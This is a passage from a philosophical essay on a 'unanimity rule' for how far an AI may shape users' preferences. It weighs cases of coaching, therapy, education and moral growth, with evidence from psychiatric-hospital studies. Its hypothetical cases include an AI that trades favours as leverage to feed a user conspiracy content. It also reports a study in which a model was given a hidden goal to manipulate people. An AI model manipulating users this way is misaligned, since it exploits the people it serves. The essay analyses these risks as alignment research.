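Bostrom and Ord extend the test with a story in which poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage. People take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than people have ever been. It would be absurd to put poison back into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the higher intelligence is better, and that it would have been good to provide the therapy even if the water had never been poisoned.

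A similar case raises a problem for the unanimity rule. Suppose a friend nags Diana into exercising every day. The nagging is part of the default, so the AI may not counteract it, because energized Diana would object. If the friend had never existed, the AI could not do the nagging itself, because tired Diana would object. The rule therefore protects Diana's active life when a friend brings it about but forbids the AI to bring about the same life. There may be a good reason to treat friends and machines differently, but that reason would be a view about who may legitimately influence Diana, and the unanimity rule was supposed to work without the designer taking such a view.

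### How vetoes multiply

Diana has only two selves. With more selves, the default becomes harder to leave, even if each self rarely objects. Suppose each self independently objects to a given policy with probability 0.1. With n selves, the policy then passes with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of selves | Probability that the policy passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
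| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

For a policy to have an even chance of passing with 20 selves, each self's probability of objecting could be no more than about 0.034. The number of selves can also grow quickly. If an AI could switch five of a person's traits on or off separately, there would be 32 reachable selves, and the chance of passing would be about 3 percent.

The assumption that selves vote independently is only for illustration, and real selves would violate it. Diana on Monday and Diana on Tuesday will probably agree about most things. If 20 selves came in five groups of four and each group always voted together, the policy would pass with probability 0.59, the same as for five independent selves. But an AI that can make people anxious, credulous or fanatical can turn them into selves who would object to nearly anything a sensible person wants.

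The table also gives the chance that a single policy passes, but an AI can search through many. If 100 different policies each had a 12 percent chance of passing, and those chances were also independent of one another, at least one policy would almost certainly pass. Searching helps less as the number of selves increases. With 100 selves, each policy has about a 1 in 38,000 chance, and the AI would have to try about 26,000 policies to have an even chance of finding one that every self accepted.

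Buchanan and Tullock argued that a rational person who did not know which side of future votes they would be on would choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no effort. But the effort of bargaining increases rapidly with the size of the group, so the same person would accept a weaker voting rule for some decisions. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they present this effort as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

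That justification applies only in part to temporal selves. Diana's selves do not need to hold meetings, and an AI that has their scores can compare the totals almost instantly. Learning the scores is harder, because someone has to find out how people in every reachable state of mind would judge every possible step. Unanimity is also harder for selves than for citizens because selves cannot pay one another. An extra objector among citizens may only raise the price of an agreement, but one among Diana's tired and energized selves may prevent any agreement.

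If a policy could go ahead despite objections from up to two of 20 selves, its chance of passing would rise from 0.12 to 0.68. However, up to two selves might then expect to end up worse off than under the default, and one of them could be natural Bob.

### What counts as doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with what would happen if the system did not exist. This gives the defender a partial answer to the swapped default. If a company launched an app that nudges Diana all day and someone proposed switching it off, the company could not treat the app as the default, because the right comparison would be with a world that never had the app. This comparison also explains why inaction deserves special treatment, since a designer is responsible for what the system adds.

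But it is often unclear what that world would be like. A social media feed has to show its posts in some order, and none of the possible orders counts as doing nothing. Researchers who study whether algorithms amplify certain content have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues list the baselines these researchers have used: a feed with the newest posts first, a different recommender system, random recommendations, and no platform at all. A reader's selves might approve of a new algorithm when the alternative is random posts but veto it when the alternative is reading a book. Carroll and colleagues sensibly advise designers to be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, but this doesn't settle which baseline to use.

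We can also call the default the person's natural development, meaning how their preferences would change without the AI. In the DR-MDP, this is what follows from the inaction policy. Outside the model, the word "natural" can mislead. If Diana's trainer keeps quiet, she will still hear from friends, advertisers and other apps on her phone, and some of them may be trying to change her too.

A person's natural development can also be a decline. Take a gambler whose stakes creep up every month. Without intervention, he becomes someone who lives for betting, and that later self can veto any policy that would have prevented the change. Kanwal and Tran say that comparing an AI's effects with what would happen without intervention works for limiting manipulation, but is not enough where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that intervening may then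 be necessary to preserve the person's agency.

They suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. They propose this comparison for limiting how far an AI may shift a student's preferences, but the tutor could also serve as the default for the unanimity rule. Invented scores for a student who is sometimes bored and sometimes keen show what that would change.

| Option | Bored student | Keen student | Passes if the default is no tutor | Passes if the default is a human tutor |
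|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Human tutor | −5 | +20 | No | Yes |
| AI tutor that sets exercises | −3 | +22 | No | Yes |
| AI tutor that plays games | +4 | +5 | Yes | No |

If the default is no tutor, the student's bored self vetoes the exercises and the games pass. If the default is a human tutor, the exercises pass because both selves prefer them to the human tutor, but the keen self vetoes the games. This higher standard lets the AI give the student more demanding work and stops it from merely entertaining them.

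But the AI cannot always supply a human tutor. Under the ordinary test, the AI always has at least one permitted policy, which is to do nothing. It loses that guarantee when the default is outside its own options. If the AI in the table could only play games or do nothing, both would fail against the human tutor, and it would have no permitted policy.

Choosing a human tutor as the default also assumes that human tutoring is an acceptable way to change a student, even though the bored student would have vetoed it. Designers decide which kinds of influence are legitimate when they pick the default, because the rule will protect whatever influence the default contains. This undercuts one of the claimed advantages of the unanimity rule, that it spares designers this decision.

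### Whether a blocked system should exist

Kanwal and Tran charge that a rule which so often recommends inaction makes alignment trivial. They add that avoiding influence is unrealistic, because any system that people use for long will shape what they want. Diana's case shows why the rule would recommend inaction so often. Whenever two selves want opposite amounts of the same thing, only the default amount passes, and every extra self could add another such conflict. How often this would happen in practice is still a matter of judgment, and Carroll and colleagues leave realistic settings with human data to later work.

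They partly accept the charge. They suggest that if a system cannot do anything that all the selves would accept, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. This is a good answer for some products. There is little reason to build a feed that could hold Bob's attention only by converting him, so the fact that the rule would leave such a feed with nothing to do is a weak objection to the rule.

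The answer is less convincing for Diana. People hire human trainers because they expect to resist exercise when the time comes. If designers abandoned every product that a tired or tempted self would veto, they would abandon products that people seek out to help them resist those selves. Not building the trainer is also bad for energized Diana, who gives −100 to every step of inaction. The unanimity rule cannot weigh her loss against tired Diana's objection, although a rule that gave each self a weight could. So a failed test is a reason to examine a system more closely, but it does not show that the system would do more harm than good.

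### Compensating the self who objects

Another reply leaves the rule as it is. Each self judges a policy as a whole, so the trainer could combine a nudge with something tired Diana likes.

Suppose the AI can also deal with an errand Diana has been dreading. Tired Diana scores a step spent on the errand 120 points above a step of inaction, and energized Diana scores the two the same. A policy with one errand and one nudge passes because it gives tired Diana 120 − 110 = 10 points more than inaction and energized Diana 200 more. In general, a policy with b errands and n nudges passes when 120b is at least 110n, so eleven errands are enough to offset twelve nudges.

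Buchanan and Tullock relied on compensation of this kind to keep unanimity from blocking every change. In their example, smoke from a factory bothers the people who live nearby. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to remove, the residents can pay a tax that covers the cost of cleaner equipment, and everyone can agree to the change even though the factory's owners could veto it. For Buchanan and Tullock, testing for unanimity is the same as testing whether some payment could secure everyone's agreement.

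Such a payment is not necessarily a bribe. The factory's owners receive money for a loss they bear themselves, and they betray no one by accepting it. Tired Diana is in a similar position if the errand matters more to her than the nudge bothers her. She is trading one thing she cares about for another, as people do when they take a tiring job for the pay.

The reply looks much worse in Bob's case, because he has Diana's scores and the same arithmetic applies to him. If an AI sorted out his tax return, and natural Bob valued that at 120 points more than inaction while conspiracist Bob was indifferent, the AI could show him a day of conspiracy theories and still pass the test. Eleven such favours would allow twelve days. Natural Bob's veto protected him completely as long as the AI had nothing else to offer, but a capable assistant can do a great deal for him.

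Bob never actually agrees to the deal, though a defender may say that natural Bob accepts it on his own terms because his horror at the content is already in his score. The AI only estimates that score, and small errors matter when it looks for the smallest package that will pass. If natural Bob really valued the tax return at 109 points instead of 120, he would lose a point from a deal the AI had approved on his behalf.

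The AI could also have done the tax return without the nudge. Compared with inaction, the errand alone would give tired Diana 120 points and energized Diana nothing, while the package of errand and nudge would give them 10 and 200. Neither option is better for both selves, so ParetoUD allows the AI to choose either one. If it chooses the package, it is using the errand as leverage. This differs from the case of residents who pay for a factory's new equipment, because they do not owe the factory that money, whereas an assistant is there to do Diana's errands.

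This suggests telling compensation from a bribe by asking whether the AI could provide the benefit without the part the self dislikes. If exercise helps Diana sleep, and tired Diana values the sleep more than she dislikes the nudge, the AI is not holding anything back, because the sleep comes from the exercise. The errand and Bob's tax return fail this test, because the AI could provide either on its own. A designer could enforce the distinction by counting every separable favour as part of the default. Tired Diana would then find the package 110 points worse than the errand alone and veto it. That would protect Bob again, but it would also end Diana's nudges.

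Compensation brings back two other problems. Under the plain unanimity rule, a self that already objects gains nothing by exaggerating how much it minds, but once the AI offers compensation, a self that claims to lose 400 points from a nudge can get more errands than one that admits to losing 110. The other problem is that some of the selves with a veto will never exist. To get conspiracist Bob to accept a good newspaper, the AI would have to add something he would enjoy, perhaps a subscription to a magazine about secret societies, which would then go to a Bob who never became a conspiracist and has no use for it.

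The trainer would do better to look for exercise that tired Diana doesn't mind. If tired Diana gave a walk with a friend 12 points and energized Diana gave it −20, both selves would prefer it to inaction, and the AI could suggest it without paying anyone. Such an option may not exist, in which case Diana stays on the couch.

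## Whether learning, education, therapy and moral growth fail the test

Diana's trainer changes little about her except how she feels about exercise. Schooling, psychotherapy and moral growth can change a person much more deeply. Many people count such changes among the best things that have happened to them, so a rule that blocked them all would be hard to defend.

Whether the unanimity rule blocks a change depends mainly on what the earlier self thinks of that change. A patient who looks for a therapist wants to change. A novice who signs up for a music appreciation course also wants to change, but has only a vague idea of what loving music would be like. Someone deciding whether to have a first child may be unable to judge the result in advance. Another patient may refuse to go into hospital but later be glad they went.

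The answer also depends on whether the rule covers only the two selves on either side of the change, as in the before-and-after version, or every reachable self, as in UD.

### Changes the earlier self wants

Suppose Omar is terrified of flying and asks an AI therapist for exposure therapy, in which a patient gradually faces what they fear until the fear fades. The treatment takes five unpleasant sessions, and twelve months of easy travel follow. Here are invented scores, relative to inaction.

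| Self | Each session | Each later month | Total for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar before treatment | −4 | +3 | +16 |
| Omar panicking during a session | −20 | +3 | −64 |
| Omar after treatment | −1 | +3 | +31 |

The before-and-after version allows the treatment because the first and last Omars both favour it. UD forbids it because panicking Omar vetoes the plan. Emotions are part of a person's cognitive state, so he counts as a self, although he exists for only a few minutes at a time.

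A designer could avoid this by treating panic as a fact about Omar's body, so that it changes the state of the world and not his cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues accept that anyone who applies the model must decide where the cognitive state ends and the outside world begins. But the designer could reclassify tiredness in the same way, and then tired Diana would lose her veto too. Reclassifying panic would also let selves that only a worse policy would produce keep their veto, such as an Omar whom a clumsier therapist had convinced that all therapy is fraud.

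Recurrent mental illness can put people in Omar's position for weeks. Some write self-binding directives, which tell clinicians to overrule them if, as they expect, they refuse treatment during a future episode. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The writer approves of the treatment beforehand and may approve again after recovering, but objects while ill. UD gives the ill self a veto. The before-and-after version gives no clear answer until someone decides whether "before" means the day the person wrote the directive or the day they refused treatment.

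Many people with bipolar disorder would side with the self who writes the directive. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey of 932 people with the diagnosis, conducted through the charity Bipolar UK. Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea and 90 thought it was not. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 411 of those said illness distorts their thinking or decisions. About a third of the 565 had experienced involuntary detention, so many knew what they were endorsing.

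The objectors are the people a veto would protect. Of the 65 who gave reasons against self-binding, 26 said their thinking when unwell was valid, and 26 objected in principle, for instance on human rights grounds. The survey may understate the number of objectors, because only about 5.6 percent of the mailing list completed it and the question began by telling people that some think self-binding is a good idea. The question was about self-binding in general, so the answers are evidence that people approve in advance of overruling a later refusal, but not that patients whose refusals were overruled were glad of it afterwards.

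Trials of therapy chatbots also enroll people who want help. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. Because the volunteers had already agreed to treatment, the trial is evidence that a wanted change can be beneficial, but it can't show what someone who refused the chatbot would think after using it.

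### Changes the earlier self cannot fully judge

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire a value they don't yet have. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who suspects she is missing something in classical music. Until she grasps its value, she may have to rely on reasons she can already feel, such as a good grade or a treat for getting through a symphony. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they stand in for the value the student hopes to have later.

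Suppose Ruth is such a student and an AI tutor teaches her class. Novice Ruth values each of ten weeks of string quartets at −2 and the course credit at 15, for a total of −5. The music lover she would become values each week at 5 and the credit at 15, for a total of 65. Because novice Ruth's total is negative, she vetoes the course, even though she signed up for it.

The problem is how the model collects Ruth's scores. As a novice, she must give an hour of Bartók the same low score whether she will be bored or enraptured when she hears it, so her scores leave out her strongest wish, to hear the quartets as a music lover would. A designer could partly fix this by recording signs of enjoyment in the state of the world. It would be simpler to ask Ruth whether she prefers the whole course to no course. She would say yes, and the course would pass the before-and-after version.

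Ruth also takes the course because she thinks she is a poor judge of music now. If the rule lets her present dislike of quartets block the course, it gives that dislike more weight than she does.

Asking about the course as a whole carries a different risk, because vague approval can cover changes the person didn't foresee. Ruth agreed to learn to love classical music. The tutor might also leave her despising the pop songs she used to share with her friends, and the later Ruth wouldn't miss them. Her original agreement would then count as consent to a loss she had never considered.

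The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot assess some experiences in advance even this dimly. These experiences teach people something they could not learn any other way, and change what they care about. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like to love their own, so they can't put a value on it. Parents can describe their lives, but nobody can be sure of reacting as they did.

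The earlier self is then like the Alice who had never thought about climbing. The before-and-after verdict depends on whether having no view counts as an objection, and UD's verdict depends on the number someone fills in. Allowing such changes is dangerous because an AI that only had to avoid objections could steer people towards the changes they were least able to judge, since people with no view of a change could not block it.

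Paul suggests deciding whether to have such an experience based on whether one wants to discover what that life would be like. The earlier self can use this wish to evaluate the options. But a wish for discovery could support entering a monastery as easily as having a child, so it may not favor one life over the other. Paul and Sunstein think assessing welfare directly might settle some cases in which people would be happy either way, although they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

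People may also underestimate how much they will change. In studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, published in 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people of all ages reported more change over the past decade than they expected over the next. They called this the end of history illusion. An earlier self with this bias might veto a course because she assumes her boredom with quartets will last.

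Later studies disagree about how much of this is a mistake. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years and expected no further change in either trait. That roughly matches how these traits develop with age, so their forecasts may have been reasonable. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found a clearer error. They asked 887 Americans how much people change between ages 15 and 90, then compared the answers with long-running studies of 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents expected the five main personality traits to change less than nearly anything else, but in the long-running studies those traits changed about as much as income, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. However,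 the respondents were judging people in general rather than forecasting their own lives.

People can be wrong about their past changes as well. Over 13 years, participants in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* came to care more about a partner's status and resources, but on average they thought they had come to care less. None of these studies recorded whether anyone had refused a change or later approved of it. But they give a reason to be wary of a veto based on a confident forecast, and equally wary of a later self's account of what the earlier self wanted.

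### Changes people refuse and later welcome

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. If his later self objects to the encouragement, the unanimity rule forbids it. If his earlier self also objects to being challenged, the rule forbids both, and the chatbot has to leave the patterns alone.

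The fullest evidence on whether people later accept what they refused comes from psychiatric hospitals. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called one defence of involuntary treatment the "thank you" theory, because it predicts that patients will be grateful once they are better. Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of arrival at two American hospitals, and about 270 of them again roughly a month after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Of the 198 who had first said they did need it, only 9 now said they hadn't.

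If all 64 had used a veto, either version of the rule would have prevented 33 stays that the patients came to think necessary and 31 that they did not. However, denying the need for hospital is different from refusing to go, and 41 percent of all the patients who denied the need on arrival had come in voluntarily. Patients who felt coerced were probably closer to actually refusing, and they changed their minds less often (20 of 45, compared with 13 of 18 who had denied the need without feeling coerced). Of the patients who denied the need and came in under a legal commitment, 61 percent still denied it afterwards.

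Patients can also come to see that they needed treatment without being grateful for it. Gardner and colleagues found little sign that coerced patients became grateful. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of patients at discharge recognized that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there. Gratitude may be more common among patients with anorexia. According to the review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, many young patients later express gratitude for compulsory treatment. According to the same review, later gratitude doesn't usually justify paternalism in medicine, though some think anorexia is an exception.

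Patients who had regained the ability to decide for themselves were more likely to approve of the decisions others had made for them than patients who had not. Owen, David and colleagues (2009), in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, assessed 200 newly admitted patients in London and found that 115 lacked the capacity to make their main treatment decision. They saw 94 of the 115 again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83 percent) said that others had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 who had not regained it but could answer, 20 (41 percent) agreed.

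This is good evidence of later approval, because it comes from people with the capacity to judge. It is weaker evidence of earlier refusal, because lacking capacity is not the same as refusing, and 14 of the 35 had been admitted without legal compulsion. The 35 are also fewer than a third of the patients who originally lacked capacity. Owen and colleagues mention another British study in which only 40 percent of involuntary patients thought, a year later, that their admission had been justified, but nobody had checked whether those patients had capacity when they answered.

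The largest of these samples, from *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016), covers 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Researchers reached 1,353 of them after three months, and 847 of those (62.6 percent) approved of their admission. The approval rate across all 2,030 would have been 42 percent if every patient they missed had disapproved, and 75 percent if every one had approved. Of the patients whom staff had forced to take medication, 57.7 percent approved, compared with 64.6 percent of the others, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms, diagnosis and country.

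All the patients in that European sample were involuntary, but some of those who approved may never have objected, so the result may not be a measure of how often refusal turns into approval. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after arriving that they wanted to be in hospital.

The hospital studies show that the unanimity rule would block some treatment that patients later endorse. They also show that many patients never endorse their treatment, and the share seems larger among those who most clearly refused. It is hard to predict which patients will change their minds. In the American study, those who accepted on arrival that they had a mental illness did so more often, but neither symptom severity nor anger about the admission predicted a change.

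### Whether later approval is evidence of benefit

A patient may approve of treatment because it helped, or because approval is easier to live with than resentment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously form to fit the options they have. In the fable behind the title, a fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour.

Elster suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, tends to reverse when circumstances do. Someone who has tried both town and country and learned to prefer the town will still prefer it after moving away, whereas someone who adapts will come to prefer wherever they live now. By this standard, approval counts for more when it outlasts the situation that produced it. The American patients gave their second interviews at home, under no legal compulsion to accept treatment. In the European study, 152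 of the 1,353 patients were still in hospital, where they may have thought it wise to agree with the doctors.

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether their patients' views had changed only because their mood had improved. A better mood should have made them look back more kindly on everything about their admission. But their ratings of how coercive and how fair it had been stayed about the same, and only their view of whether they had needed hospital changed. This suggests that they had learned something about their condition, though some may have been ambivalent all along and readier to admit it once nobody was pressing them.

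The London results are hard to explain by resignation alone. Patients who had not regained capacity had just as much reason to accept what had happened, but they approved half as often as those who had regained it. The patients who had recovered could see that they were better, although some might have recovered without treatment.

People who say they approve of a change may only be resigned to it. Some of the patients in *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* had given up resisting, and one took the tablets for fear of months on a locked ward and forced injections. Others had come to believe that being in hospital was good for them. Both groups might tell an interviewer that they accepted their admission.

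Making a choice can change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people, after choosing between two options, come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect is most common when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Later approval is therefore least informative for people like Ruth or a new parent, who did not know what they were choosing. A patient who firmly refused hospital had a strong preference and did not choose the outcome, so this effect is less likely to explain a change of mind.

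Benefit can also be measured without asking patients whether they approve of their treatment. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) used the nearly random assignment of patients to evaluating doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study cases in which one doctor would hospitalize a patient and another would not. In such cases, involuntary hospitalization made both death by suicide or overdose and criminal charges more likely in the following months, as *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* reports. The finding doesn't cover patients whom every doctor would hospitalize, and the approval studies looked at other patients in other places. But it gives reason to be cautious about inferring benefit from a high approval rate, especially as follow-up interviews cannot include patients who have died.

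Later approval therefore supports a limited conclusion. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argued that it may show others were right not to give the earlier refusal too much weight, but that it doesn't cancel that refusal.

Adaptation can also distort the earlier self's judgment. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk. A woman who grew up hearing that mathematics was not for girls may turn down an AI tutor, and the unanimity rule will protect her refusal. Anyone who dismisses later approval as adaptation should be ready to dismiss some of the earlier self's vetoes for the same reason. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them can show which ones are. That appraisal helps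 only if it has not adapted along with the preference.

### When the values in question do the judging

Moral growth sometimes raises no special problem. If a man is ashamed of his flashes of contempt for beggars and wants to be rid of them, the before-and-after version of the rule lets an AI help him. The harder case is someone who refuses to improve because of their present values.

Walter dislikes the immigrants who have moved into his street. His AI assistant could encourage him to go to his neighbours' dinners, and after ten of them he would come to like the newcomers. His present self rates each dinner −5, because he thinks the two groups should keep apart, while his later self would rate each one +8. The totals are −50 and +80, so his present self vetoes the plan.

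In the other cases, we could question the earlier self's judgment without taking sides about the values in dispute. An ill patient may be unable to weigh a decision, and a novice hasn't heard much music. But Walter may be healthy and clear-headed. He objects to the dinners because of the prejudice they would remove, so requiring his approval would allow the prejudice to prevent its own removal.

His later approval doesn't settle whether the change was good either. The improved Walter would be glad to have changed, but a tolerant man whom an AI had turned into a bigot might be just as glad. As with Bob and Diana, the scores are the same for a good change and a bad one, so the unanimity rule blocks both. A defender may reasonably count this as a strength, because an AI with permission to improve people's morals would rely on somebody's idea of improvement, which could be wrong. But the rule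 also protects Walter's prejudice as firmly as it protects another person's decency.

Part of that loss falls on Walter's neighbours. If panicking Omar blocks his own therapy, he bears most of the loss himself. But if Walter blocks the dinners, his neighbours must go on living next to a man who despises them, and they have no vote. Under the rule, their interests count only as far as one of Walter's selves cares about them.

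Some prejudiced people would approve of the change by their own present standards. Walter may pride himself on his hospitality without having noticed that he denies it to half the people on his street. If hospitality matters enough to him, he may score the dinners above inaction despite his discomfort. Or his dislike may rest on a false belief about crime, and correcting that belief might change his verdict.

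Children's moral education fits the rule badly. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desire through habit back to Aristotle, and note that modern institutions deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance. Few small children ask for this. A six-year-old who hates sharing would veto an AI tutor that taught her to share, and the later self who would approve might not exist until the teaching had worked.

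Conversations with an AI can change what people believe. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to argue them out of it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants had agreed to a conversation but not to giving up the belief, and the drop in belief doesn't show whether they would have refused the change beforehand or approved of it afterward.

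AI can also change minds by worse means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of persuading participants about public policy, finance or health, and in one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. Again, the results don't show that anyone refused the change or later approved of it. They do suggest that how much a belief changes is a poor guide to how the AI changed it. If Walter's opinion of his neighbours rose after a month of talking to his assistant, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it had reasoned with him or manipulated him.

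### Which kinds of growth get through

The verdicts differ sharply between the two versions of the rule.

| Change | Before-and-after version | UD |
|---|---|---|
| Omar seeks therapy | Passes | Fails if his panic counts as a self |
| Ruth takes a course she half understands | Passes if someone asks her about the whole course | Fails on the scores she gives each step |
| Someone has a first child | Passes only if having no view counts as not objecting | Depends on the number someone fills in |
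| A patient refuses hospital and later approves | Fails | Fails |
| A man ashamed of his prejudice tries to lose it | Passes | Fails if any reachable self objects |
| Walter loses a prejudice he wants to keep | Fails | Fails |

The charge that the unanimity rule forbids education and therapy is therefore largely right about UD, because a single frightened or corrupted self can veto a change that the person asked for. But it exaggerates what the before-and-after version forbids. That version permits most of what adults choose to learn, the therapy they seek out, and the correction of faults they are trying to fix. It does block treatment that a patient refuses, lessons that a child resists, and moral growth that conflicts with the person's present values.

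We don't know how much good those vetoes would prevent. The hospital studies come closest to measuring it, but they cover adults in a crisis, so they are weak evidence about bored pupils or prejudiced neighbours. And since the rule restrains only the AI, a neighbour could still persuade Walter to come to dinner.

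## Asking idealized selves instead of actual ones

Omar's self during a few minutes of panic can block his therapy, and Ruth's present self, bored by string quartets, can block the course that would end her boredom. Neither objection seems strong enough to justify a veto. One remedy is to consult people as they would be if they knew the facts, reasoned well and had time to reflect. The idealized self then holds the veto instead of the actual one, so objections that come from ignorance or a passing mood no longer block the change.

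Pettigrew's before-and-after test already includes a step like this, since it uses the judgments people would make about a nudge under idealized conditions. It matters a great deal how much the idealization changes a person, which can range from correcting one wrong number in a student's head to working out what she would value after a century of thought.

### Correcting only the facts

Suppose Joan wants a place on a nursing programme, and her AI tutor could enrol her in a twelve-week statistics course. She gives each week of the course −2 points and a place on the programme 60. She believes that one in ten of the people who take the course get a place. The true figure is six in ten, and without the course she has no chance. If p is her chance of a place after taking the course, her total relative to inaction is

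60p − 24.

With p at 0.1, the total is −18 and she vetoes the course. With p at 0.6, the total is +12, so her corrected self approves. The correction changes only that probability, not how much she dislikes statistics or wants to be a nurse.

Asking an idealized self does not guarantee approval. Joan breaks even when p is 0.4, so if the true value of p were 0.3, her corrected self would refuse the course too.

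Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, finds mistakes of this sort easy to explain. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine but not poison, so drinking it was a mistake by her own preferences, and we can recognize this without guessing at hidden preferences.

The DR-MDP makes part of this correction automatically. A self's expected total averages over what would really happen under the policy, whatever that self believes. If a designer learns only that Joan gives a place 60 points and a week of statistics −2, her expected total will be +12 and she will have no veto. Her false belief affects the result when the designer asks her to score the course itself, because her answer then includes her guess about the results of taking it. The simplest version of the remedy is therefore to ask people how much they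 value outcomes and to forecast those outcomes from evidence.

Correcting beliefs can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not do, because it gives the designer information about where the scores came from. Conspiracist Bob enjoys the content because he believes it. Once we correct his beliefs, he will probably stop wanting it, and he may no longer object to a good newspaper. Tired Diana and energized Diana may agree on all the facts. Tired Diana may know that exercise would energize her and still want to stay on the couch, in which case correcting her beliefs would not remove her veto.

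### What a knowledge of the facts leaves unchanged

Walter's refusal to have dinner with his neighbours is harder to correct. He gives each of the ten dinners −5 points. Suppose 2 of the 5 points come from a false belief that the newcomers have brought burglaries to the street, and the other 3 from his conviction that the two groups should keep apart. Correcting the belief about burglaries raises his total from −50 to −30, but he still vetoes the plan.

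Crime figures cannot refute the conviction, because it is a view about how people ought to live. Walter may know every fact that a tolerant neighbour knows. Belief and value will also be harder to separate in practice than in 2 and 3, since people sometimes adopt a false belief because it suits a dislike they already have, and may adopt another after giving up the first.

To get Walter's approval, the designer has to idealize more than Walter's knowledge, perhaps by supposing that he would be more sympathetic on reflection. That may be true of him, but the designer may also be assuming the desired verdict, because a Walter imagined without prejudice will approve of losing his prejudice.

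Moods raise a similar difficulty. In another of Hausman's examples, a friend who is nearly diabetic takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her. To call the second helping a mistake by her own standards, we have to say that her preference the next morning is truly hers and that the sight of the mousse distorted her preference at the party. Hausman doubts that an outsider can know this. She may really be someone who often indulges and feels guilty, or a repressed epicure who has never shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

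Panicking Omar and tired Diana resemble the friend at the party. To take away their vetoes, we have to judge that people decide better when they aren't panicking or tired. This is plausible for Omar, who asked for the treatment when he was calm, but less obvious for Diana, who might reasonably want an evening on the couch.

Ruth is already informed and calm. Even if she learned every true statement about Bartók, she would not know what it is like to love his quartets, so a self that differed from her only in its factual beliefs would be as bored by them as she is.

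### From the ideal observer to extrapolated volition

Philosophers developed richer idealizations long before anyone needed a test for AI influence. They disagreed about whom to idealize and what question the idealized judge should answer.

| Account | Who is idealized | What changes | What the judgment settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth (1952) | An imaginary observer | Knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact; is impartial, calm and consistent | Whether an act is right |
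| Brandt (1979) | The person | Repeatedly and vividly considers the available facts | Which of the person's desires are rational |
| Railton (1986) | The person | Has full knowledge of their own make-up and circumstances, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination | What is good for the actual person |
| Yudkowsky (2004) | Humanity | Knows more, thinks faster and comes closer to the character people wish they had | What a very powerful AI should do |

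Roderick Firth's ideal observer would avoid the problem of Walter's prejudice, because an impartial judge does not share his wish for separation. If the observer favours the dinners, that is a reason to think they are right, but Walter still has not agreed to them, because the observer is someone else.

Richard Brandt left the judgment to the person. He proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people repeatedly confront their desires with relevant facts, as vividly as possible, and see which desires remain. The therapist supplies information but no values, so if Walter still wanted separation afterward, his desire would count as rational. Brandt also limited the facts to those available at the time, so even this idealized person can be wrong.

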